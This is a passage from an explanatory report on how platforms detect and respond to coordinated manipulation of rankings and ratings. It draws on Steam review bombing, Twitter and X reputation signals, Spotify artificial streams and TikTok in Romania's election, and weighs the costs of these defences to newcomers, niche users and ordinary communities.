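The method works less well for users with little history. Even for a user who has never flagged anything, 1/(Q + 1) must be no larger than the limit α, where Q is the user's number of records. A limit of 2% therefore requires at least 49 records. That limit would rarely remove anything on Kuaishou, where most users flag fewer than 0.1% of videos, but a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 records. Half the users in the study watched more than 4,600 videos in the month and would soon have enough records, but a new or occasional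 user would not.

For newcomers, De Toni and colleagues suggest starting with a standard cutoff and adjusting it as feedback arrives, or borrowing one from friends or users with similar behaviour. Borrowing would expose users to manipulation again, because a group could create accounts that resemble typical newcomers and use them to flag everything. A standard cutoff is safer until the user has enough records.

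The formula also does no filtering for people who never press the button, however much they dislike some of what they see. That group would include most of Kuaishou's users, since about 71% of those in the original sample flagged nothing in the month.

### Changing the sender's feed first

These results support a general rule that negative signals should first change the sender's own feed and affect other people only after further checks.

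A press on "not interested" can have an immediate and strong effect on the sender's own feed. It is good evidence of what that person wants to see, but much weaker evidence of what strangers want. If a campaign member presses it insincerely, only their own feed gets worse. De Toni and colleagues cite research in which people often expected the button to work this way, reducing similar content without penalising the item or its creator.

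Before the presses affect anyone else, the operator can check several things:

- **Exposure.** Five hundred presses from a million viewers mean much less than 500 from 2,000.
- **How people arrived.** The operator can count only presses from people to whom the ranking itself showed the item. Members of a campaign often arrive through a shared link, so this would exclude many of them.
- **Independence.** If the accounts have often acted together before, their presses should count for less than the same number from unconnected people.
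- **Breadth.** Dislike from people who usually disagree with each other is better evidence of a bad item than dislike from one camp.

These checks should also apply to the data that trains the model. Otherwise a group could affect other people's feeds through the risk predictions, even if every user had an individual cutoff. The pre-launch stress test can measure this effect if it includes simulated "not interested" presses.

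### Coordinated blocks and reports on Twitter

In 2023, an organised group could reduce how widely Twitter's recommendation algorithm showed someone's posts. The algorithm gave each account a reputation score, which fell when other people unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported the account. Soon after Twitter published part of the code, an Argentine developer complained that the score allowed "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse", according to CyberScoop's *Twitter's recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* (2023).

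The problem has an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, the US government's record of it, states that attackers exploited the weakness in March and April 2023. It doesn't identify the targets or give the reach they lost, so it is better evidence that the weakness existed than of how much damage it did. The entry is marked as disputed, and Twitter replied that letting these actions affect the ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

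Twitter had reason to count blocks against an account, because when thousands of strangers independently block an account that sends them spam, other users benefit from seeing it less. But the same number of blocks from an organised group is weak evidence of what anyone else wants. Under the rule, each block would have hidden the account from the person who blocked it, and the shared score would have changed only after the platform checked whether the blocks were independent.

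One Twitter user suggested to Elon Musk, the company's owner, that only mutes, blocks and reports from accounts with a blue check mark should count. That would have made fake accounts more expensive. But it would also have ignored everyone without a check mark, including people with good reason to complain, while still counting complaints from any organised group whose members had one.

Another part of the same system was closer to the rule. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out, the large negative weight on predicted dislike let people improve their own feeds by telling the system what they didn't want.

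### How X treats these signals now

X still uses predictions of this kind. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes an earlier release of the code, in which the model predicted each viewer's chance of pressing "not interested" or of muting, blocking or reporting. X has since published weights for these predictions. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists the following values from the code as of early December 2026:

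| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like, for comparison | 0.708 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| Not interested | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X has increased the penalty for "not interested" several times since August, when it was 43.2. As in the 2023 formula, the weights apply to predictions, not to actual presses. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that someone will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points in that person's feed. A predicted chance of about 33% that the person will like the post would offset this loss.

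*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code X released in August, uses this distinction to correct a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. That figure came from dividing the weight of a report by the weight of a like at the time.

The formula mostly follows the rule, because it ranks a post by what each viewer is likely to dislike. But the model learns from many people's behaviour, so an organised group's reports could still raise the predicted risk for other viewers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also notes that coordinated reports might affect moderation and safety systems outside the formula. The published weights alone aren't enough to determine how large these effects are.

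Small changes in the predictions may matter because the weights are so large. If a group's reports raised the predicted chance of a report from 0.05% to 0.10%, the post would lose another 0.117 points, the same as if the predicted chance of a like fell by 17 percentage points. When the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, X also moves the post below every post with a positive score. A group might therefore need only a small effect on the model to push a borderline post to the bottom of many feeds.

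X also responded to the complaint about recourse when it began testing a tool in August 2026 that shows people any labels on their accounts or posts "that might limit visibility", as Social Media Today reported. This could help the target of a campaign notice that something is wrong. Fixing it would also require an appeal process and a way for the platform to remove the effect of the false signals.

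### When a report has to affect other people

The rule fails when the harm falls on someone other than the sender. If a post reveals a person's home address, hiding it from that person does nothing to protect them. The same is true of a credible threat or a video of child abuse. A report about illegal content has to affect what other people see, sometimes within minutes.

This is why it helps to have separate buttons for "I don't want to see this" and "this breaks the rules". De Toni and colleagues make the same distinction and study only the first kind of feedback, because a report of a violation can lead the platform to review or remove the item for everyone.

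The operator should not treat the number of these reports as proof of a violation. One credible report should be enough to start a review, and further reports about the same post should not start another. The decision should depend on the post's content. If the possible harm is severe, the operator may need to hide the post during the review, so a campaign could briefly suppress a lawful post. Reviewing such cases first would shorten the suppression, but a group could still overload the reviewers by reporting many different posts.

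The EU's Digital Services Act covers part of this problem. Article 16 requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. Article 23 requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit obviously unfounded notices and then suspend the processing of their notices. Suspension helps against a few persistent abusers, but not against a campaign in which thousands of people each send one false report.

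Downvotes and low ratings are another exception. People use them to tell others what they think, so limiting them to the sender's own feed would defeat their purpose. An operator can still hide a downvoted post from the person who voted, but to protect everyone else's rankings it has to rely on the checks above and on limits to each account's influence. Those limits won't stop a large group of real people from driving down a score, so a site that shows public scores also needs a plan for review bombing.

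## Choosing a response while a campaign is running

A plan for review bombing or any other campaign has to cover the first few hours, when the operator can see that something odd is happening but doesn't know who is behind it. The table lists seven responses the operator can choose from, from mildest to harshest. Its speeds are rough estimates because platforms rarely publish their response times.

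| Response | Effect on the ranking | Speed | Can the operator undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | None | Immediate | Nothing to undo | Everyone who sees the manipulated ranking |
| Delay score updates | New signals wait before they count | Immediate | Yes, apart from the lost time | Genuine hits, and buyers who needed a warning |
| Discount suspect signals | They count for less, or not at all | Hours to days | Yes, by recalculating | Honest users who acted at the same time |
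| Show users what happened | None directly | After an investigation | Partly, because people remember a label | Critics with a real grievance |
| Restrict who may rate | Only some people's signals count | Immediate, if a check already exists | Yes, apart from ratings people never gave | Honest people who can't pass the check |
| Reverse the effect | False signals leave the counts and the training data | About a day for counts, longer for a model | Yes, if the operator kept the original data | Items that were really popular |
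| Remove accounts | All the accounts' future signals stop | Immediate | The account can return, but not the lost activity | People who lose their accounts |

How sure the operator needs to be depends on the response. Let p be the probability that the activity is manipulation, B the harm a response prevents if it is, and C the harm the response does if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

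p > C/(B + C)

A response that would prevent nine times as much harm in a real campaign as it would cause in a false alarm is worth taking once the probability of a real campaign exceeds 10%. If the response would cause 19 times as much harm in a false alarm as it would prevent in a real campaign, that probability needs to exceed 95%. Quick and effective appeals reduce the harm from a false alarm, so an operator that offers them can act sooner.

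### Watching, and holding signals back

Valve, the company that runs the game shop Steam, starts with a tool that looks for unusual review activity on every game in close to real time. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reproduces the March 2019 statement in which Valve described it. The tool alerts a team of people, who investigate, and does not try to explain the activity itself. When Valve ran the tool over Steam's whole review history, Valve found many reasons for unusual periods, and off-topic review bombs were only a small number of them.

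Automating the team's judgement would be difficult. In a thesis on Steam, Ribeiro trained a model to recognise review bombing from changes in the topics and timing of reviews and from the concentration of negative ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of incidents a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.67. A detector with that score might miss a third of the incidents, and a third of its alarms might be false.

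Watching is risky if the ranking responds quickly to new signals, because a false push can attract genuine clicks before anyone has investigated. Delaying new signals prevents this if somebody uses the time to check them; otherwise the burst just arrives later. In 2022 Amazon's Prime Video held user reviews of its series *The Rings of Power* for 72 hours while it looked for bad-faith ones, and X makes new Community Notes wait at least half an hour. A delay also holds back warnings from early buyers who have found a serious fault.

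Reddit has a weaker form of delay. Moderators can hide the scores of new comments for up to a day, but votes still affect the comments' order. Hiding scores stops readers from copying earlier votes, but it doesn't slow down an organised group.

### Discounting a burst without deleting it

If Valve's team decides that a burst of reviews is an off-topic review bomb, it marks the period, notifies the developer and leaves every review from that period out of the game's score. The reviews stay readable on the site. Valve considers a complaint off-topic if it doesn't affect how happy a future buyer would be with the game.

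Suppose a game has 5,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, and normally gets ten more a day. A campaign posts 1,500 negative reviews over four days, while 40 ordinary customers also post reviews. The score falls to about 69%. Excluding all reviews from those four days restores it to 90% but also discards the 40 ordinary ones. Those 40 are under 1% of the lifetime total, but about 13% of the ordinary reviews behind Steam's separate 30-day score. If a software update broke the game that same week, the discarded reviews would include warnings about the problem, which are the reviews buyers would need most.

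Valve acknowledged in 2019 that honest reviews would be lost in this way, because its staff could not read every review. It expected little harm to accuracy, since review bombs tend to be temporary.

Deciding what counts as off-topic is harder. After long debates, Valve put complaints about digital rights management (DRM, which restricts how buyers can use a game) and about changes to licence terms in the off-topic category, because the typical player cares less about them. However, Valve's current guidance for developers, *User Reviews*, describes a game's business practices as a valid subject for reviews. A complaint about DRM can therefore count towards the score on its own but may not if it is part of a large burst of similar complaints, which gives players who sincerely dislike DRM reason to object.

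By contrast, when a moderator marks a single review as off-topic, Steam shows it less prominently but keeps it in the score.

Steam also limits the effect of a lower score. Valve says the score doesn't affect a game's algorithmic visibility in the shop unless it falls below 40%, when Steam becomes less likely to feature the game. The campaign in the example would therefore not have changed the game's visibility, which would have taken more than 6,250 negative reviews. A threshold like this protects popular games well but leaves small, divisive ones vulnerable. For example, a game with 200 reviews, 45% of them positive, would fall below 40% after 26 more negative reviews.

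An operator can also discount particular accounts. Steam users can mark reviews as helpful, and these votes determine which reviews shoppers see first. Digital Trends' *Quality over quantity* reports that Valve found a few people rating more than 10,000 reviews of a single game. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve still trying to stop Steam user review manipulation* adds that they tended to push negative reviews up and positive ones down, and that 11 million people had rated reviews in all. Valve responded by counting the votes of extreme outliers differently. This carries little risk because hardly any honest user behaves that way, but like other limits on single accounts, it does little against a large group.

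### Telling users what happened

Steam's store pages show when Valve has excluded a period's reviews from a game's score, and users can change a setting to include excluded reviews in every score they see. Someone who cares about DRM can therefore overrule Valve's decision for themselves. Valve hasn't published how many people use the setting, but most people leave settings alone, so the default still matters most.

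A notice can also give a campaign's participants the attention they wanted. Valve tells developers to find out what caused a burst of reviews and to fix the problem if the complaint is justified. It advises against arguing with reviewers in public because, in its experience, arguing only keeps the reviews coming. It also says that bursts subside within a few days and that it has seen no correlation between review bombs and sales. If that is right, a discreet note on the page is usually enough, but Valve has not released the supporting data.

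### Restricting who may rate

Anyone with recorded playing time can review a game on Steam, but only reviews from people who bought it on Steam count towards the score. In September 2016, Valve introduced restrictions based on where people had obtained a game, and customers complained that articulate reviews from people who had bought the game elsewhere had become hard to find. Valve (2016) adjusted the display a week later. The following year it also stopped counting reviews from people who had received the game free, according to PC Gamer's *Steam review scores will no longer include unpaid games of any kind*.

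The film site Rotten Tomatoes made a similar change in 2019. In February it stopped accepting audience comments on films before their release. In May it introduced a default audience score that counts only people whose ticket purchase it can confirm. At first it could confirm only tickets from Fandango, its sister company, so someone who had paid in cash at a cinema could still post a rating but not affect the default score. A purchase requirement works well against people who have never seen the film, but less well against fans, because they would have bought a ticket anyway.

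Hacker News, a forum where readers vote on links about technology, lets users downvote comments only after they collect enough karma, a reputation score earned mainly from other people's upvotes. Users can't downvote submitted links, but they can flag them. The site also forbids people to ask others for upvotes, and penalises the submissions, accounts and websites involved. This rule covers sincere supporters with real accounts, who aren't covered by most platforms' rules on inauthentic behaviour. It can also punish a writer whose readers organised the votes without asking the writer.

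In August 2025 Steam began showing shoppers a game's review score for their own language. PC Gamer's *Steam launches language specific review scores* reports that a game with more than 2,000 reviews gets a separate score for each language with at least 200. Valve's stated reason is that a game may have a poor translation or other regional problems. Kotaku also connects the change to review bombing by players in particular regions, which used to lower the score for everyone.

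The switch to separate scores for each language protects shoppers who use other languages from a campaign, but it makes each language's score easier to move. Suppose a game has 2,500 reviews, 200 of them in Polish, and 90% are positive in every language. Before the switch, 100 hostile Polish reviews would have lowered everyone's score to 87%. Now they would lower the Polish score to 60% and leave the other languages' scores unchanged.

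### Reversing the effect on counts, charts and payments

Music services have a stronger reason than review sites to reverse manipulation, because they pay for each stream. Spotify's *Artificial Streaming* defines artificial streams as those that don't reflect a genuine intention to listen, including streams from bots. These streams earn no royalties, don't count towards public totals or charts, and don't help the song in recommendations. In serious cases, Spotify may also remove the song from its playlists or from the service.

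Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* describes a daily process that removes artificial streams from public totals. An artist's private statistics may still include some of them, so the two can differ. Spotify doesn't say how long its recommendations take to recover. Removing artificial streams doesn't remove the genuine streams they led to, as with the most-read lists.

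Spotify also charges labels and distributors, the companies that deliver artists' music to streaming services, for artificial streaming. The distributor FUGA gives the charge as €10 per track per month. Spotify says only that it applies to "very high rates" of artificial streaming. *Artificial streaming on Spotify*, by the distributor DigDis, gives the threshold as more than 90% of a track's streams in a month being artificial.

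A percentage threshold is hardest on unknown artists. A track with 500 genuine streams a month would cross 90% after about 4,500 artificial ones, whereas a track with a million would need 9 million. The artist may also have had nothing to do with the artificial streams. EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines*, written by a distributor that passes the charge on to its artists, reports that people have added songs, without the artists' knowledge, to playlists that bots then stream, and that the artists still got the €10 charge.

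To contest a decision, an artist has to explain to their distributor or label how they promoted the song, and that company then takes the case to Spotify. This is difficult for someone who did no promotion and doesn't know where the streams came from. Ignoring false streams can be justified whoever caused them, but a charge should require some evidence about who was responsible. Otherwise anyone could hurt an artist by sending them false streams.

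### Removing accounts when outsiders can't check

In late August 2026, X announced it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and data centres' strain on the grid. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) calls this X's first public takedown in years.

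DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Platforms often gave outside researchers the posts from removed accounts. The platforms could see internet addresses, devices and login patterns, while the researchers could follow a campaign across several sites. Technical evidence might place a network in China without showing who ran it or whether the government directed it. The researchers sometimes disagreed with a platform's description.

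They could also check whether anyone had paid attention. In October 2022 Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84% received no likes. The most successful network had 31,303 engagements. DiResta's point is that a network's size shows effort but doesn't prove impact, and the same caution applies to the 200,000 accounts.

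Nobody outside X can estimate how many of those accounts belonged to ordinary people without access to the data. If X was wrong about 1% of them, it misidentified 2,000 users. An operator that removes a large network should therefore give independent researchers enough data to test its conclusions, while protecting the privacy of anyone it wrongly included.

Removing accounts may also delay a campaign only briefly. At the Cambridge researchers' average price of $0.10 for an X phone verification, replacing the verifications for 200,000 accounts would cost about $20,000. Removal also stops the operator from observing what the accounts do next. The operator may learn more by quietly discounting their signals for a few days first, provided they aren't causing other harm.

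### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Romania's intelligence services reported a large TikTok campaign in his favour. On 6 December, two days before the planned second round, the constitutional court annulled the result. The decision was unanimous and relied partly on those intelligence findings, according to *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024).

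The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December, under the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. The investigation covers TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content, and the risk that coordinated or automated activity could manipulate its recommender (SCL, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The Commission drew on the declassified Romanian reports, third-party reports, and TikTok's own risk assessments and internal documents (The Diplomat, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks*, 2024).

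The European Commission's investigation into TikTok's role in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections had no deadline (Fortune, 2024), and early in 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, confirmed that it was still open. Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, called for "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings" (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026).

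On 8 October 2026, nearly 22 months after the European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok over the Romanian elections, a spokesperson said the Commission was still requesting large amounts of information from TikTok and might use evidence from other European elections. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover.

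In November the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender over "rabbit holes", in which the system keeps showing people similar and potentially harmful videos. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) describes this as the first time the Commission has found that a social platform's recommender may break the act. The finding doesn't settle whether TikTok handled the Romanian campaign properly.

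TikTok says it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences in 2024. That shows there were organised attempts to influence Romanians, but it doesn't show how much of Georgescu's reach came from false activity rather than real supporters. Measuring this would require comparing his actual reach with a simulated run that left out the false signals. TikTok has the logs for such a test, but neither it nor the Commission has published one.

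The case also shows why an operator can't leave the decision to regulators. The two rounds of voting were only two weeks apart. In that time TikTok could have held back or discounted suspicious engagement, but it couldn't undo what voters had already watched. The court could only cancel the vote, which also discarded the choices of everyone the campaign never reached. Before an election, an operator should decide who can authorise each response and make sure those people are available at night and at weekends.

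### How much of the rules to publish

If a platform announces that it ignores accounts with more than 100 votes a day, manipulators will cast 99. This is the main argument for secrecy, and platforms mostly don't disclose exact thresholds. When Valve announced that it would weight the "helpfulness" ratings of Steam reviews, it didn't reveal how many "helpful" votes make someone an outlier, as Prima Games' *Steam will now be weighting review 'helpfulness' ratings* points out. Valve said in the announcement that it had until then tried to show only the "simple math" behind its ratings, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Valve makes further changes to Steam reviews*. Hacker News publishes a general account of its ranking, which divides a story's points by a power of the story's age. It also lists other influences, such as flags, anti-abuse software and moderators' decisions, but not their weights.

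Secrecy harms people the system has wrongly penalised. An artist who doesn't know which streams Spotify rejected, or why, can't show that the streams were genuine. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because organised groups learn how the system works by trial and error, as the Chinese fan clubs did. They can divide the testing among thousands of members, which a single artist or reviewer usually can't do.

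A compromise is possible because manipulators and people appealing a decision need different information. A manipulator benefits most from knowing the exact cutoff and seeing immediately whether an attempt has worked. Someone appealing needs to know what the operator did, which dates and activity it affected, what kind of evidence it used, and how to reach a person who can change the decision. The operator can provide this without revealing the cutoff. It can also publish in full any rule that still works when everyone knows it, such as counting only buyers' reviews. X goes further by publishing the code for Community Notes, which makes some attacks easier to plan.

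The European Union's Digital Services Act sets minimum requirements for transparency and appeals. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, but not the exact thresholds. When a platform demotes or otherwise restricts a user's content for breaking its rules, Article 17 generally requires it to give a statement of reasons that covers the facts and any use of automation. Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain free of charge and bars platforms from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 also lets people take the dispute to an outside body.

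These rights fit a demoted post or a suspended account better than a discounted vote. When Valve excludes a review from a game's score, the review stays visible, so it is unclear whether the reviewer could demand an explanation. The operator should still explain any decision that affects an identifiable group. Steam's public notices about excluded periods come close to doing this.

### A song whose streams triple overnight

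Suppose a song normally gets 20,000 streams a day and suddenly gets 60,000. From past investigations, the operator estimates that one in five such jumps is artificial, so p starts at 20%. It has also estimated the harm on each side, in arbitrary units. The figures are invented.

| Response | Harm if the streams are genuine | Harm prevented if they are artificial | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
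| Keep the extra streams out of recommendations for a day | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Leave them out of charts and public totals | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Withhold their royalties | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Remove the song | 190 | 10 | 95% |

At 20%, only the first response is justified. The song keeps its usual place in recommendations while staff look at where the extra 40,000 streams came from. Spotify's advice to artists lists warning signs, including listeners in places where the song had no audience before, streams from unexplained sources, and a short-lived rise in followers. None is conclusive, because a song can become popular in a new country for ordinary reasons.

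The extra streams come from 35,000 people, most of whom searched for the title soon after a television drama used the song. The operator releases the held streams into the recommender. The artist has missed one day of extra recommendations because of the mistaken hold.

**A fan club.** The streams come from 5,000 long-standing accounts that each played the song eight times. Each account played 24 minutes of audio, at three minutes a play, and the volume settings suggest that people could hear it. These streams are genuine, so they should earn royalties and stay in the public total, but they are weak evidence of what people outside the fan club would enjoy. The operator could count at most two plays per account per day in its recommendations, which would reduce the group's contribution from 40,000 streams to 10,000. It should apply the same limit to every song and publish the limit, since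 people who know it would still need more accounts to get round it.

The streams come from 400 accounts that each played the song 100 times from one obscure playlist. In past investigations, this pattern appeared in 60% of artificial jumps and 1% of genuine ones. This raises the odds that the jump is artificial from 1:4 to 15:1, a probability of about 94%. That is enough to exclude the streams from the charts and withhold their royalties, but not to remove the song.

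A hundred plays each is not enough evidence to ban the 400 accounts. A hundred plays of a three-minute song take five hours, and a devoted fan could reach that by leaving a phone running overnight. The operator would need evidence of common control, such as hundreds of accounts on the same few devices, and a person should review that evidence before the operator bans any account.

The streams alone don't show that the artist paid for them. If the playlist also contains songs by dozens of unrelated artists, its owner may have added this artist's song without asking, perhaps to make the list look normal. Accusing the artist would require further evidence, such as a payment record or the same pattern across the artist's other releases after a warning.

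If the operator had not held the streams back, the recommender might already have shown the song to 30,000 new people, 3,000 of whom played it. Those plays should earn royalties. To decide whether the song should stay in recommendations, the operator should compare its 10% play rate with the rates of other songs shown in the same position. If they also get 10%, the operator has no reason to demote the song further or to keep giving it extra exposure.

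The operator should send the artist a notice with the date, the number of rejected streams, the name of the playlist and a direct way to reach a reviewer. If the appeal succeeds, the operator can correct the totals and pay the royalties within days. It should also give back some of the missed exposure. Hacker News does something similar when its moderators give good links that attracted too few votes a second chance at the front page.

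## Costs to ordinary users, and campaigns that improve recommendations

Defences against campaigns also harm people who have never joined one. They harm some more than others, and researchers have measured only some of the harms.

### Newcomers pay for other people's fake accounts

Influence limits, age requirements and vouching all give new accounts little influence. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed why this disadvantage is hard to avoid when anyone can open another account for free. In their model, strangers meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points.

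Suppose established players cheat every newcomer once, and newcomers put up with it. An established player who cheated another would gain 1 extra point. But they would have to return under a new name to escape the bad reputation, and would then lose 1 point to the next established player they met instead of gaining 1. Anyone who expects to stay would therefore lose more than they gained by cheating another established player. However, each meeting between a newcomer and an established player produces 1 point in total instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better as long as new names are free.

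That proof concerns cooperation and doesn't measure what newcomers to a recommender lose. The evidence from real communities is indirect. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) found that newer Reddit accounts responded most strongly to positive feedback. Afterwards, they followed community norms more closely and wrote posts similar to the one that had earned the feedback. A ranking that hides newcomers' posts probably weakens this effect. In *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016), a member of NoSleep, a Reddit community that had tightened its rules after a surge of newcomers, told interviewers that he now contributed less often. But those rules covered what people could post, not how posts were ranked, and one interview can't show how common his reaction was.

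Detectors may also treat new accounts more harshly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Reviewers Being Treated Equally?*, studied software that finds fake Yelp reviews by combining information about each review, its author and the product. An established reviewer's genuine reviews make their fake ones look less suspicious, but someone with two or three reviews lacks this protection. Liu and colleagues argue that honest newcomers therefore face a higher risk of false detection. Their measurements, however, show that the detector ranked fake reviews more accurately among people with few reviews than among people with many. This means that established spammers escape more easily, but it doesn't show what share of honest newcomers the detector wrongly flags.

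### Communities that act alike for ordinary reasons

The best measurements of harm concern groups whose members naturally do the same things. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a detector on ten state-linked Twitter campaigns and four sets of ordinary accounts: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and a random selection. The detector used the number of accounts that retweeted each other, or that posted the same text, links or hashtags within a minute of each other.

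| Test, using a week of activity at a time | Campaigns to ordinary groups | Alarms that were correct | Campaign activity caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the detector had trained on | 1 to 3 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Unfamiliar groups | 1 to 3 | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| Unfamiliar groups | 1 to 9 | 28.3% | 71.5% |

Most groups an operator encounters will be unfamiliar, and campaigns will usually be much rarer than one in ten. Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the detector most often mistook ordinary activity for a campaign. On three of those days, politicians were reacting to the State of the Union address, a declaration of national emergency or Remembrance Sunday. The other seven had little coordinated activity and no obvious explanation, so allowing for major events would not have prevented most of these errors.

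Members of Congress can telephone the platform if it suspends them, but smaller groups often can't. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes a tightly coordinated community of activists holding a protest, which a detector based on coordination alone would have flagged as malicious. Another community coordinated much less, but its most coordinated members also used the most propaganda, which the researchers took as a sign of malicious intent.

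Researchers have warned of other kinds of bias without measuring them. *HOFA* (2023) and *BotPercent* (2023), which both present bot detectors, warn that such tools may inherit prejudices from the language models they use. *BotPercent* leaves detecting and reducing that bias to future work. Asking the public to report suspicious accounts wouldn't remove the unevenness. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) analysed requests to the bot-checking tool Botometer and found that people check fandom accounts less often than other accounts. The study offers three possible reasons: stereotypes about who runs bots, checkers who rarely come across fandoms, and a shortage of checkers who don't speak English.

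### Niche items and unverified people

Most defences put new and niche items at a disadvantage because they require more evidence before acting on a rise in popularity. Allouah and colleagues' modified median, for example, holds back a video equally whether 20 people love it or 20 fake accounts promote it.

Studies of defences often miss this loss because they report accuracy for all users together. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023), for instance, compares overall accuracy before and after adding its defence and reports no drastic fall. Suppose 2% of users have niche tastes, and a defence cuts the share of good recommendations they get from 40% to 20%. If other users are unaffected, the overall share falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

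A ranking that counts only verified accounts excludes people who can't prove their identity. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* notes that many of these 800 million are children whose births were never registered. UNESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* adds that 2.9 billion people have no digital ID they can use for online transactions, and that exclusion most affects women, rural communities and the less educated. Many of these people don't use the platforms, so the figures are only an upper limit on how many people a verification rule could exclude for lack of documents.

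Other people have documents but have good reasons to keep them private. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses. Charging an entry fee instead would protect their privacy but exclude anyone for whom the service isn't worth the price. Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community, with no link to their legal name. This would suit a dissident but may not help someone without documents, because the issuer still has to make sure nobody gets two.

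### How a campaign can teach a system about a minority

A ranking can also fail people with unusual tastes when nobody is attacking it, and a campaign may then help them. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, represent a recommender's task as a table of numbers for how much each user likes each item, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The system can't learn every number, so it uses a standard method called singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns of different strengths, and keeps only those stronger than a cutoff, t. It then recommends each user's highest-scoring item and breaks ties in favour of the most popular.

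Suppose two popular songs have 100 fans each and two niche songs, A and B, have 9 fans each. Every fan scores one song 1 and the rest 0. Each song then forms its own pattern, whose strength is the square root of its number of fans, so each popular song has strength 10 and each niche song has strength 3. If the system drops patterns weaker than t = 5, it drops both niche songs. It then has no information about what their 18 fans like, so it recommends them a popular song that they don't enjoy.

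Now suppose 40 fans of the popular songs, 20 from each, deliberately play song A.

| Members' engagement with song A | Strength of song A's pattern | What song A's fans get | What the 40 members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | A popular song | Their favourite |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | A popular song | Their favourite |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | Song A | Their favourite |
| 1.2 | 6.7 | Song A | Song A instead of their favourite |

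At 0.5, the members have wasted their effort. At 0.8, the system keeps the pattern, song A's nine fans get the song they want, and nobody is worse off. At 1.2, the system estimates that the members prefer song A to their own favourites. Song B's fans gain nothing in any of the three cases.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a group will succeed if its members' engagement, η (eta), meets two conditions. It must be below the top rating of every mainstream user, so that members keep getting their own favourites. It must also satisfy

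t² < min(s², η²C + p) − η × √n × V

Here s is the strength of the weakest mainstream pattern, C is the number of members, and p is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's real fans (9 in the example). The number of popular items is n, and V is the largest total rating that the members give to any one of them. More members and more engagement raise the term η²C. The last term subtracts for overlap, because an item that attracts the same people as a popular one is harder to recognise as a separate taste. The formula overestimates how many members are needed in the example, giving a minimum of 56 when 40 are enough.

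The proof assumes that the item's fans like nothing else and that mainstream users have no interest in niche items. Fedorova and colleagues prove similar results for overlapping tastes, but they don't have a simple way for a group to find the right amount of engagement in that case.

### Why the platform may gain too

In this model, activists protesting against the platform can make it better off. In the example, if the platform's goal is accuracy, measured by how much users like its recommendations, its total rises from 200 to 209. If its goal is engagement, its total rises from 218 to 250, because 40 people each add 0.8.

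The gain in engagement is less impressive than it looks. The model counts a play by someone who doesn't enjoy the song as equal to any other play of the same size, and it leaves out the members' time. The operator could also solve the problem without a campaign by setting the cutoff below 3. The system would then serve the fans of both niche songs, including song B's, who have nobody campaigning for them. But the operator would have to do more to learn what people like, for instance by showing niche songs to more listeners.

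### The Goodreads experiment

Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where readers keep virtual shelves of books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 readers of young-adult fiction. For each reader, the model was given four books published in 2015 and had to pick the two that the reader had shelved. On 21,310 other readers, it got at least one book right 98.8% of the time, compared with 83% for random choices.

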